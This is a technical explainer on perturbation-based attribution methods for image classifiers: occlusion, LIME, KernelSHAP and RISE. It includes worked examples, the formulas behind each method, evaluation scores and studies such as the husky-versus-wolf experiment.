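# Perturbation-based attribution: explaining model predictions by masking, from LIME and RISE to Sobol indices

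## What does it mean to explain a prediction by masking?

Perturbation-based attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by hiding parts of the input, running the model again on what remains, and recording how much the output changes. The result is an attribution, which is a score for each part of the input that shows how much it contributed to one output of the model. Researchers developed many of these methods on image classifiers, and images are the easiest place to start, but the same procedure also applies to the words of a text and the units inside a network.

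An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns a number for each class in a fixed list, such as 0.93 for "pomeranian" and 0.02 for "tennis ball". The numbers usually come from a neural network with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which part of the photograph produced the 0.93. It may have been the dog, or the lawn behind the dog if most of the pomeranians in the training photographs stood on grass. Measuring accuracy does not show which, because a classifier that relies on lawns can be right as often as one that relies on dogs if the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs.

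### Occlusion

The simplest masking method, called occlusion, covers one part of the input at a time and measures how the prediction changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to test whether an image classifier was locating the object or just using the surrounding context. The classifier was an eight-layer network that they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They placed a grey square over part of a test image, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this with the square in new positions until it had passed over the whole picture. Plotting each probability at the square's position gives a heatmap. In their heatmaps, low values mark the important places, but many later authors plot the drop in the score instead, so that high values mark importance.

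One of their images contained a pomeranian and a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top label became "tennis ball". In another image, of a car with lettering on it, the lettering produced the strongest response in the network's fifth layer, but the final score depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside a network is therefore a poor guide to what the output depends on. These maps show that the network could rely on the object itself, but they cover only three test images, so they don't measure how often it did.

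Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, write the attribution of a patch $p$ as a plain difference:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output on the image $x$. A positive value means that the patch supported the class. A negative value means that the score rose once the patch was gone, so the patch had counted against the class.

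Each masked input requires a query, which is one run of the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, moved a square of 64 by 64 pixels in steps of 8 over images of 224 by 224. If the square stays inside the frame, it has 21 positions in each direction, which makes 441 masked images plus the original. The size of the square is a compromise, because a small one can leave so much of the object in view that the score hardly changes, and a large one gives a coarse map.

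### The choices behind every method

Occlusion looks like a direct measurement, but its user has settled four things before the first query.

1. The regions, meaning the units to hide as a whole. They can be the cells of a grid, superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which a segmentation algorithm finds) or, in a text, words.
2. The baseline, meaning whatever goes in place of a hidden region. Zeiler and Fergus used grey; *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) records a variant with random pixel values. The choice can change the attribution considerably.
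3. The masks to try. A mask is a list of numbers, one for each region, from 0 for hidden to 1 for kept. On a grid, occlusion uses only masks with a single 0.
4. The summary, meaning the arithmetic that turns the recorded outputs into one score per region. For occlusion it is a subtraction.

The view of these methods as one family comes from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*. They found that 26 existing methods all simulate removing features from a model and measure the effect. They classify the methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The first choice corresponds to the baseline above, and the third covers both the masks and the arithmetic. It helps to keep the masks and the arithmetic separate, because two methods can run the model on the same masks and compute different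 scores from the outputs.

The behaviour is most often the model's prediction for one input, which can be measured in more than one way. Zeiler and Fergus recorded a probability, whereas Sarpong and Commey take $f$ to be the raw class score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of "pomeranian" can fall either because its own score fell or because the score for "tennis ball" rose.

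The inventory that Covert and colleagues compiled includes most of the well-known methods for images:

| Method | What replaces a hidden region | What the method reports |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Drop in output when one region is hidden |
| Prediction difference analysis | An average over likely contents, given the surroundings | Drop in output when one region is hidden |
| RISE | Zeros | Mean output over the masks that keep the region |
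| LIME (for images) | A default value, such as grey | Weights of a simple additive model fitted to the outputs |
| Meaningful perturbations | Blur | A set of regions whose removal makes the output low |
| Extremal perturbations | Blur | A set of regions that keeps the output high |
| FIDO-CA | Content from a generative model | A set of regions that keeps the output high |

(The entry "zeros" for occlusion does not really conflict with the grey square. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every input, so a pixel of average colour reached their network as a zero.)

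Covert and colleagues treat their three choices as independent, and they tested this claim by mixing them, which gave more than 60 new methods. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes the same point about occlusion. Keeping the subtraction but replacing the fixed value with an average over the data gives a new version of occlusion with different formal guarantees. Readers therefore need to know the regions and the baseline to identify the computation behind "occlusion" or "LIME" in a paper's methods section.

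Covert and colleagues trace the idea of explaining a prediction by removing parts of the input to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century rule of scientific inference that compares two cases alike in everything except the suspected cause. A network cannot run with pixels missing, so in practice "removal" means replacing them with other values. According to Covert and colleagues, a proper substitute for removal must make the output depend only on the regions that remain, and the output must equal the ordinary one when nothing is hidden. A constant colour meets both conditions, but a blur fails the first because the blurred patch still carries traces of what it replaced.

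Occlusion is a black-box method because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It works on any architecture and on models that sit behind a web interface. White-box methods also need the model's gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input or internal value) or its internal activations. Grad-CAM, a widely used example, weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients. White-box access saves a great deal of computation. The simplest gradient maps take one forward and one backward pass, while the occlusion run above took 442 queries.

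### How researchers score an attribution

Three scores are common in the literature. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two of them, which need no human annotation. The third compares the map with outlines that people drew.

To compute the deletion score, one sets the image's pixels to zero in order of attributed importance, starting with the most important, and records the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Lower is better, because the probability should drop sharply early on if the map correctly identifies the pixels that matter to the prediction.

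To compute the insertion score, one instead starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again with the most important first. A higher score is better, since a good map should raise the probability again after only a few pixels are restored.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the highest point of the map. The point counts as a hit if it lies on an annotated object of the class in question, and as a miss otherwise. The score is the share of hits, averaged over classes. The paper's own tests allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the object.

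Pointing-game results need a baseline for comparison. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5% on the VOC07 test images, where many objects are large and central, and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO images. The game also measures agreement with human annotators rather than with the model. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars by the road, for which a correct map would score a miss. Deletion and insertion avoid that problem but share another with perturbation-based explanations, because they also mask the input.

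Occlusion performs passably on these measures. On ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues obtained a deletion score of 0.142 and an insertion score of 0.662 for occlusion with ResNet50, a standard image network, and 0.116 and 0.592 with the older VGG16. The other methods in their comparison (Grad-CAM, LIME and their own RISE) did better on all four scores. Some of the gap could come from an obvious limitation of using a sliding square, which can be shown with a very small model.

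### An example with four regions

Suppose that an image has four regions and that $z_1$ to $z_4$ record whether each one is present (1) or hidden (0). The model's output is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.6\,(z_1 \text{ OR } z_2) + 0.3\,z_3$$

where the bracket equals 1 if at least one of the two regions is present. One can picture a photograph of a car in which regions 1 and 2 hold the two visible wheels, region 3 the windscreen and region 4 a patch of sky. Either wheel is enough for the classifier, the windscreen adds something of its own, and the sky has no effect. The 16 possible masks produce only four different outputs:

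| Regions present (region 4 makes no difference) | Output |
|---|---|
| None of 1, 2 and 3 | 0.1 |
| Only 3 | 0.4 |
| 1 or 2 or both, without 3 | 0.7 |
| 1 or 2 or both, with 3 | 1.0 |

With all four regions visible, the output is 1.0. Occlusion hides one region at a time. Hiding region 1 or region 2 leaves the output at 1.0, because either one alone keeps the bracket at 1. Hiding region 3 lowers the output to 0.7, and hiding region 4 changes nothing. The attributions for regions 1 to 4 are therefore 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.

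Each of these numbers correctly measures the effect of hiding that region alone, but they are badly misleading as an explanation of the prediction. The wheels carry the largest term in the formula, yet they receive the same score as the sky. The four attributions add up to 0.3, although hiding the whole image lowers the output by 0.9. If the model had needed both wheels, with AND in place of OR, each wheel would have received the full 0.6 and the total would have been 1.5, which is too high instead of too low.

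The tie with the sky affects the deletion and insertion scores. Occlusion puts region 3 first and leaves the order of the others open. If the wheels come next, deletion takes the output through 1.0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, an area of 0.51 (joining the points by straight lines, with the full width counted as 1). If the sky comes second, the output stays at 0.7 for one step longer and the area is 0.66. Insertion, starting here from the fully hidden image, gives 0.74 for the first order and 0.59 for the second, so the first order does better on both scores.

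Real classifiers can behave this way, and *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) deliberately creates such a case, which it calls feature saturation. It optimises two image features so that each alone produces the same output as both together. Removing one while the other is present therefore leaves the output unchanged. The paper argues that a sound explanation should give the two features equal credit, but occlusion does so only in the sense that it gives both zero.

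Sarpong and Commey describe the limitation using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what a region adds over every order in which one could reveal the regions. In the example, it gives 0.3 to each of regions 1, 2 and 3 and 0 to region 4, which adds up to the full 0.9. Occlusion estimates this average from only the case in which all the other regions are already present. Sarpong and Commey add that the estimate is unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside, but independence cannot be sufficient. Even if the four regions were independent, occlusion would still give region 1 a score of 0 instead of its Shapley value of 0.3, because the overlap between the wheels lies in the model's formula, not in the data.

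A larger square would help only if the wheels were next to each other, since a square that covers both also covers whatever lies between them. A mask that hides only regions 1 and 2 reveals the wheels' effect, because the output falls to 0.4, a drop of 0.6 that no single-region mask can produce. With four regions, we can try all 16 masks. But the number of masks doubles with each additional region, and even a coarse 7 by 7 grid has about 563 trillion, so any method that hides several regions at once has to use a small selection of them.

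## How does LIME turn random maskings into a weighted list of regions?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses random masks that each hide about half of the regions. It runs the model on every masked input, then fits a simple additive formula to the outputs. The coefficients of the formula are the attribution. In the car example, one mask in four hides both wheels, so the outputs contain the information that occlusion missed.

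*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and applied it to text and images. The image software now differs somewhat from the version in that paper. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's default settings and derives mathematically what it computes.

### The algorithm step by step

With the default settings, a run on one image goes as follows.

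1. A segmentation algorithm called quickshift divides the image into superpixels. It treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the points around the places where they are densest. The images in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments had about 60 superpixels on average.
2. LIME draws 1,000 masks. In each one it keeps or hides every superpixel on the toss of a fair coin.
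3. It builds the masked images by painting each hidden superpixel in that superpixel's own mean colour, runs the model on them and records the output for the class in question.
4. It gives each mask a weight, which is larger the closer the mask is to the full image.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of superpixels present.
6. It highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually the top five. The user can also display the most negative ones in another colour.

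The fit in step 5 minimises a weighted sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of masks and $d$ the number of superpixels, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps superpixel $j$ and 0 if it hides it, and $y_i$ is the model's output. The part of the bracket after $y_i$ is the surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the network on versions of this one image. The penalty makes the fit a ridge regression, with $\lambda = 1$ by default. The weights are

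$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad D_i = 1 - \sqrt{1 - h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the share of superpixels that mask $i$ hides. $D_i$ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the mask and the list of all ones. The bandwidth $\nu$, 0.25 by default, sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance.

A mask that hides a quarter of the superpixels therefore has a weight of 0.87, one that hides half has 0.50, and one that hides three quarters has 0.14. The weights favor images close to the original, which is where the "local" in LIME's name comes from, but coin tosses hardly ever produce such images. With 60 superpixels, about three quarters of the masks hide between 26 and 34 of them, and their weights run only from 0.61 down to 0.39, so in practice LIME describes how the model behaves on images that are about half hidden.

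The 2016 paper made different choices at nearly every step:

| Step | Original paper | Software defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden superpixel | Grey | Its own mean colour |
| Drawing a mask | First a random number of superpixels to keep, then which ones | A coin toss for each superpixel |
| Distance for images | L2 (ordinary straight-line distance) | Cosine, between masks |
| Fit | K-Lasso | Ridge regression |

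K-Lasso first selects $K$ superpixels with a lasso regression, which pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and then sets their weights with ordinary least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the length of the explanation in advance because, they argue, nobody can read one with hundreds of weights. They used $K = 10$ on a photograph that the Inception network labelled "electric guitar" (0.32) ahead of the correct "acoustic guitar" (0.24). The highlighted superpixels included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. How the masks are drawn also matters, because drawing the number of kept superpixels first makes every number equally likely. With 60 superpixels, about a tenth of the masks then hide five or fewer, which almost never happens when a coin toss decides each superpixel.

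Mixing the two sets of choices can break the method. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran the LIME software with a width of 0.25 but used the L2 distance between masks, which the original paper had recommended for images. L2 distance grows with the number of hidden superpixels, whereas the cosine distance never exceeds 1. In their version of the formula, a mask that hides one superpixel has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one that hides half of 20 superpixels has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The weighted squared errors are then so small compared with the penalty that the fit sets every coefficient close to zero. On 100 ImageNet photographs, with 2,048 masks each, the surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the outputs. The results also varied greatly between random seeds, which a later section discusses. With the cosine distance, the penalty does little harm. Garreau and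 Mardaoui set $\lambda$ to zero in their analysis because, with 1,000 masks and at most about 100 superpixels, the error term is far larger than the penalty.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME's coefficients vary with the random masks drawn, but Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, for any model with bounded outputs, they converge to fixed values as the number of masks grows. Their theorem also gives a number of masks that guarantees a certain precision, but that number is too large to use in practice. It grows with $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ is the bandwidth, and this factor alone exceeds $10^{40}$ at 60 superpixels and the default bandwidth. They acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when $d$ is large or $\nu$ is small. The bound covers the worst case, and in their own experiments 1,000 masks gave coefficients close to the predicted limits.

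The limit is linear in the model. If a model's output is the sum of two parts, its LIME explanation is the sum of the explanations of the parts.

The formula for the limit is complicated in general, but it becomes simple when the kernel is so wide that all masks have practically the same weight:

$$\beta_j = 2\,\big(E[f \mid \text{region } j \text{ kept}] - E[f]\big)$$

where $E$ is an average over the random masks. This follows from ordinary regression. When the inputs are independent coin tosses, the coefficient of $z_j$ is its covariance with the output divided by its variance. The variance of a fair coin toss is 1/4, and the covariance is half the difference in the bracket, so the ratio is twice the difference. And because each region is present in half of the masks, the formula is the same as the average output with the region kept minus the average output with it hidden. Occlusion makes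 that comparison once, with everything else visible. LIME averages it over all combinations of the other regions.

In the shared example, $f = 0.1 + 0.6\,(z_1 \text{ OR } z_2) + 0.3\,z_3$. At least one wheel is present in three quarters of the masks and the windscreen in half, so the average output is $0.1 + 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.7$. When region 1 is present, the OR term is always 1 and the average rises to 0.85. The region's coefficient is twice that rise, $2 \times 0.15 = 0.3$. Region 2 has the same coefficient by symmetry. Keeping region 3 also raises the average to 0.85, and keeping region 4 leaves it at 0.7. LIME's attributions are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the wheels no longer get the same score as the sky.

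Ribeiro and colleagues found the same contrast on real data. They trained classifiers on product reviews and limited each prediction to at most ten words, so they knew which words the classifiers used. They then checked how many of those words each method recovered. LIME found more than 90% of them. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing.

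The surrogate is still a crude description of the model. In the example, its intercept is 0.25, so it predicts 0.25 for the fully hidden image, where the model outputs 0.1, and 1.15 for the full image, where the model outputs 1.0. It misses all 16 outputs by exactly 0.15, too high when both wheels are present or both hidden and too low when only one is present, because an additive formula cannot express that either wheel is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing the user the result. In the example, the surrogate accounts for 75% of the variance in the model's outputs. They also point out that no list of superpixels can explain some models, such as one that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

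The kernel's bandwidth determines where the result falls between two familiar answers. A very narrow kernel gives weight only to the full image and the masks with one region hidden, so the fit reproduces occlusion, with coefficients of 0, 0, 0.3 and 0. A very wide one gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. With the default bandwidth of 0.25, all 16 masks and no penalty, the coefficients are about 0.19, 0.19, 0.29 and −0.01. These intermediate values arise because there are only four regions. If we add 56 more patches of sky, almost every random mask hides close to half of the regions, so the weights become nearly equal and each wheel gets about 0.29. For photographs with dozens of superpixels, the wide-kernel formula is therefore a good guide to what the default settings compute.

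### A shape that crosses several superpixels

Garreau and Mardaoui also apply their theory to a shape detector, which works like the wheels example but with AND in place of OR. It returns 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than some threshold, and 0 otherwise. They assume a greyscale image with black as the baseline, so hiding any part of the shape makes the detector return 0.

If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0, as one would want. If the shape touches $p$ superpixels, the detector fires only when a mask keeps all of them, which happens with probability $1/2^p$. Given that one of them is present, the probability rises to $1/2^{p-1}$. The coefficient of each of them is twice the difference between these probabilities, or $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 1/2 for two superpixels and 1/4 for three. The researchers checked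 this on a handwritten digit with 1,000 masks and the default penalty, repeating the test five times for each shape. The measured coefficients agreed with the theory.

The formula doesn't include how much of the shape each superpixel contains. If 99% of the shape lies in one superpixel and a sliver crosses into the next, both superpixels get a coefficient of 1/2. This describes the model correctly, since it fails without the sliver, but moving a boundary by a pixel or two can halve a coefficient.

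Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as evenly divided among the superpixels, but the shares add up to the whole only when $p$ is 1 or 2. With five superpixels, each gets 1/16, for a total of 0.31. With ten, each gets about 0.002, and a random mask keeps all ten only once in 1,024 times. In more than a third of runs with 1,000 masks, the detector would therefore never fire on a masked image, and every coefficient would be zero. Real networks are rarely this strict, and their scores usually decline gradually as parts of an object are masked. Still, the result suggests that LIME will understate the importance of objects that the model recognises only as a whole, and that a finer segmentation makes this worse.

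### KernelSHAP

The Shapley value of each superpixel in the same detector is $1/p$, so the shares always add up to 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression can produce Shapley values if one changes the weights. They called the resulting method KernelSHAP. It drops the penalty and gives a mask that keeps $k$ of $d$ regions the weight

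$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

With four regions, each mask that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4, and each mask that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. A nearly empty image therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, unlike under LIME's kernel. The formula divides by zero for the full image and the fully hidden one, and the resulting infinite weight means the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's kernel and penalty as heuristic choices, and they prove that among additive explanations only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The attributions must add up to the output, a feature absent from the input must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when a change to the model increases its contribution or leaves it the same.

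On the shared example, KernelSHAP returns the Shapley values given earlier, which match LIME's wide-kernel limit, but its intercept is 0.1 instead of LIME's 0.25. The surrogate now matches the model on both the full image and the empty one. The coefficients agree because the overlap involves only two regions. If any one of three wheels had been enough to add the 0.6, LIME would have given each wheel a quarter of it and KernelSHAP a third.

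The exact solution needs all $2^d$ masks, so KernelSHAP usually uses a random sample too. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) cites proofs that the sampled estimate converges to the right values and that its bias vanishes as the sample grows. Implementations often pair each mask with its complement, which hides what the first one kept. According to *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, this greatly reduces variance. These sampling methods don't determine what to put in a hidden region. Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP by default fills it in a way that ignores how the hidden features depend on the visible ones.

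### The link to integrated gradients

LIME needs 1,000 queries because it treats the model as a black box. Garreau and Mardaoui found that for some networks, integrated gradients, a white-box method that needs far less computation, picks out many of the same superpixels. Integrated gradients gradually fades a baseline image into the original, averages the gradient at each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value. If the model is a weighted sum of pixels, adding up these products within each superpixel gives LIME's limit exactly. A smooth network might be close enough to linear between the two images for the match to hold roughly.

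To test this, they took 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and 1,000 full-size photographs from the 2017 ImageNet challenge. For each image, they compared the five superpixels that LIME ranked highest with the five that had the largest sums of integrated gradients. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Random choice among 60 superpixels would score about 0.05.

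| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

An index of 0.35 means the two lists share between two and three superpixels out of five. The overlap falls as the networks get deeper, which fits the idea that it depends on near-linearity. The drop between the two halves of the table is harder to interpret, because the images and segmentation settings changed along with the networks. The 0.99 also comes from a network that classified only 35% of images correctly.

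The gradient version used 20 steps per image, so it needs far less computation than LIME, but it requires access to the gradients and only partly matches LIME's results. It also fails on models that aren't smooth. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero everywhere, so integrated gradients would give every superpixel zero, while LIME would still work. The overlap between the two explanations doesn't show which is better where they differ, and Garreau and Mardaoui did not test that.

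### The husky and wolf study

The best-known evidence that LIME's maps are useful to people is a small experiment in the 2016 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

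The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten test photographs with the classifier's predictions, which were correct except for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible feature.

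| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and it concerns a kind of fault that measuring accuracy on similar photographs would miss. But the researchers had planted the flaw, and it was unusually easy to see on a map because snow fills whole superpixels away from the animal. We can't infer from this experiment how often LIME would reveal an unplanted fault. The researchers also didn't compare LIME with another method, and a plain occlusion map might have exposed the snow just as well. There was no control group, so some students may have thought of snow just because they were looking at the same ten pictures a second time. And since the students never saw a sound classifier, we can't tell whether the explanations made them better judges or only more suspicious.

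In another experiment in the paper, crowd workers judged which of two text classifiers would do better on new data, using explanations from either LIME or the greedy method that removes words one at a time. They did well with both, and somewhat better with LIME.

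## How does RISE build a heatmap from random masks?

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) also hides about half of the image at random, but it does not fit a surrogate model. A pixel's score is the model's average output over the masks that keep that pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues designed it to score individual pixels because they thought LIME's superpixels might not match the areas that matter to the model.

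### From an average to a weighted sum of masks

Let $M$ be a random mask, $M(\lambda)$ its value at pixel $\lambda$, and $I \odot M$ the image $I$ multiplied by the mask pixel by pixel. RISE defines the importance of the pixel as

$$S(\lambda) = E\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

An image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, but one set of masks serves all of them. To see why, write the average as a sum over every possible mask $m$. Each output then counts in proportion to the probability of $m$ given that the pixel is visible. That probability is $P[M = m] / P[M(\lambda) = 1]$ if $m$ keeps the pixel and zero if it doesn't. Multiplying by $m(\lambda)$, which is 1 or 0, covers both cases:

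$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda) = 1]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M = m]$$

For a mask of zeros and ones, $P[M(\lambda) = 1]$ equals the expected value $E[M(\lambda)]$. Replacing the sum over all masks with an average over $N$ random ones gives the estimator:

$$\hat S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{E[M(\lambda)]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

The heatmap is therefore a sum of the masks themselves, each multiplied by the output it produced.

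The output $f$ can be any single number. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, ResNet50 reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They also applied RISE to a captioning model, using the probability of the next word given the image and the words so far. This gave separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one caption, and a map for "white", a word that was not in the caption.

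### How the masks are made

RISE does not toss a coin for each pixel. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it makes a mask as follows.

1. It draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each cell to 1 with probability 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.
2. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly into each other.
3. It cuts out a window of 224 by 224 at a random position.

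Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not masking pixels independently. Small changes to individual pixels can sharply change a network's output, as in adversarial examples, so a speckled mask might measure that sensitivity instead of the importance of the content. Independent masking would also allow $2^{50,176}$ possible masks instead of $2^{49}$, so a good estimate would need more samples. The interpolation avoids hard edges in the masked image and makes the heatmap smooth. The random shift varies where the cell boundaries fall.

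After interpolation, the mask also contains values between 0 and 1, which dim a pixel without hiding it, so the condition $M(\lambda) = 1$ no longer describes exactly what RISE computes. The estimator is a weighted average of the model's outputs, in which an output counts half as much for a half-dimmed pixel as for a fully visible one.

A mask value of zero can replace a pixel with a colour other than black. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that multiplying an image by the mask after preprocessing is equivalent to using a constant baseline image. With the usual preprocessing, that constant is the average colour, as in Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test.

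Masks can also act on tokens instead of pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes an extension called Transformer Input Sampling, for networks that cut the image into patches and process each patch as a token. The method samples subsets of the tokens, which according to the review improves localisation at the patch level.

### The shared example and the link to LIME

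In the car example, the averages computed for LIME are already the RISE scores. The table shows these scores after subtracting the overall average output of 0.7 from each and doubling the result.

| Region | RISE score | Minus the average | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wheel) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 (wheel) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 (windscreen) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 (sky) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

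The sky has no effect on the model's output but still scores 0.70. A RISE score therefore has no meaningful zero, and only the differences within a map are informative. Even a region that lowers the model's output for the class can have a high positive score, though it will be below the average. Comparing raw scores between two images is unreliable because the image with the higher average output will look more important everywhere.

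The last column of the table matches LIME's attributions with a very wide kernel, because Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for that case gives twice the difference between a region's RISE score and the average output. For a keep probability $p$ other than 1/2, the factor 2 becomes $1/(1-p)$. With the same regions, baseline and coin tosses, the two methods therefore converge to the same ranking as the number of masks grows. In practice their heatmaps differ because both use a limited number of masks, and because RISE masks a shifting grid with zeros while LIME masks superpixels with their mean colours.

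### Sampling noise

The estimator divides by the expected value of the mask, not by the number of masks that actually kept the pixel. This adds noise that has nothing to do with the model. Suppose a model ignores the image and always outputs $c$. Every pixel should then score $c$. But if $K$ of the $N$ masks happen to keep a pixel, the estimator returns $cK/(pN)$. The standard deviation of $K$ is $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, so the standard deviation of the score is

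$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

For $c = 0.7$ and $p = 0.5$, this is 0.07 with 100 masks and about 0.008 with 8,000. These figures apply to masks of zeros and ones. Interpolation averages neighbouring cells, which, away from the edges of the image, reduces the noise by about a third. Plotting software often scales the colours to run from the lowest score to the highest, so even this model, which doesn't use the image, would get a heatmap with bright spots.

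Dividing by the observed total, $\sum_i M_i(\lambda)$, fixes this. For the constant model, every pixel then scores exactly $c$. Drawing the masks in complementary pairs has the same effect at $p = 0.5$, because each pair keeps every cell exactly once.

When the output varies, the correction removes only part of the noise. In the car example, we can work out how reliably 100 random masks separate a wheel from the sky, and compare this with a plain linear regression on the same masks (LIME without its kernel and penalty):

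| Arithmetic | Wheel minus sky | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, dividing by the expected mask | 0.15 | 0.107 | 1.4 |
| RISE, dividing by the observed total | 0.15 | 0.042 | 3.5 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 | 0.042 | 7.1 |

With the original estimator, the sky outranks a given wheel in about one run in twelve. With the observed total, this happens in less than one run in a thousand. The regression does even better because it accounts for which other regions each mask kept. RISE would need about 25 times as many masks to match it. The regression's advantage will be smaller for models that an additive formula describes badly, and it needs many more masks than there are regions.

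A recent measurement shows how slowly RISE settles on a real model. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather-forecasting networks, compared RISE maps from independent sets of masks. Their average correlation was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. These two numbers fit a simple rule. If each map is a fixed pattern plus noise whose variance falls as $1/N$, the correlation between two maps is $N/(N+k)$ for some constant $k$. The second figure implies a $k$ of about 480, and the rule then gives 0.06 for 32 masks, as measured. By the same rule, a correlation of 0.9 would take roughly 4,300 masks. The test covered only nine variants of a few weather cases, so the constant could be quite different for photographs, but a RISE map from a few hundred masks deserves suspicion until a second run agrees with it. (The next section compares this convergence with that of Sobol estimators.)

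### The 2018 results and later comparisons

On the ImageNet validation images, Petsiuk and colleagues obtained these scores with ResNet50:

| Method | Masks | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | None | 0.123 | 0.677 |

RISE also came first with VGG16, using 4,000 masks, although its deletion score was only slightly better than LIME's (0.098 against 0.101, where lower is better). In the pointing game, RISE competed only against white-box methods and beat them all with VGG16. With ResNet50 it came close to the best method, scoring 88.9% against 90.6% on VOC07.

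RISE had eight times as many queries as LIME in the ResNet50 comparison. This gap overstates the unfairness, since the way RISE calculates scores requires more masks, but the experiment can't separate the merits of the method from the effect of the larger budget. It also can't separate the effect of how each method calculates scores from the effect of the regions it uses, because LIME must give every pixel of a superpixel the same score. The deletion score may also have favoured RISE because it sets pixels to zero, much as RISE's masks do.

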